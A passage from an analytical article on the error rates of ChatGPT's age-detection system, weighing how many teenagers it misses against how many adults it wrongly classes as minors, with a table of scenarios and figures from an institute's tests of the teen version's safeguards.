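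If the system missed 12% of minors at random, it would miss three accounts in a row less than once in 500 tries. So either the institute's accounts looked very different from those of real teenagers, or the system misses far more than 12% of minors who register as adults. The second explanation is plausible if the 12% also covers teenagers who gave their real age, who are much easier to classify.

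Adults have had the opposite problem. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has classed some adults as teenagers, and that some of them see the identity check as an invasion of privacy. It gives no rate, but even a low one would affect many people because ChatGPT has so many adult users. The institute cites a total of more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults and the system correctly classes 88 million of the 100 million minors, different error rates for adults would have these effects:

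| Adults wrongly classed as minors | Number of adults affected | Adults' share of everyone classed as a minor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

OpenAI can miss fewer teenagers by classing more doubtful cases as minors, but it will then misclassify more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. An adult classed as a minor loses access to some content until they verify their age by giving an image of their face or an ID to another company. A teenager classed as an adult gets the adult version, with advertisements and without the extra safeguards.

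The value of those safeguards is disputed. The institute found that the teen version firmly refused sexual role play. But it named a hotline in 23% of its replies to test messages that psychiatrists said called for a crisis resource, down from 33% on teenagers' accounts before the launch. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing.

Complaints don't reliably show which error is more common. Adults placed in the teen version get a notice and have a reason to object, while teenagers with adult accounts may prefer them and say nothing. Age checks have the same bias, because the people most likely to verify their age are adults who want to leave the teen version. These checks can help OpenAI estimate how often it misplaces adults, but to estimate how many teenagers it misses, it would need the true ages of a random sample of users, including those it has classed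 as adults.
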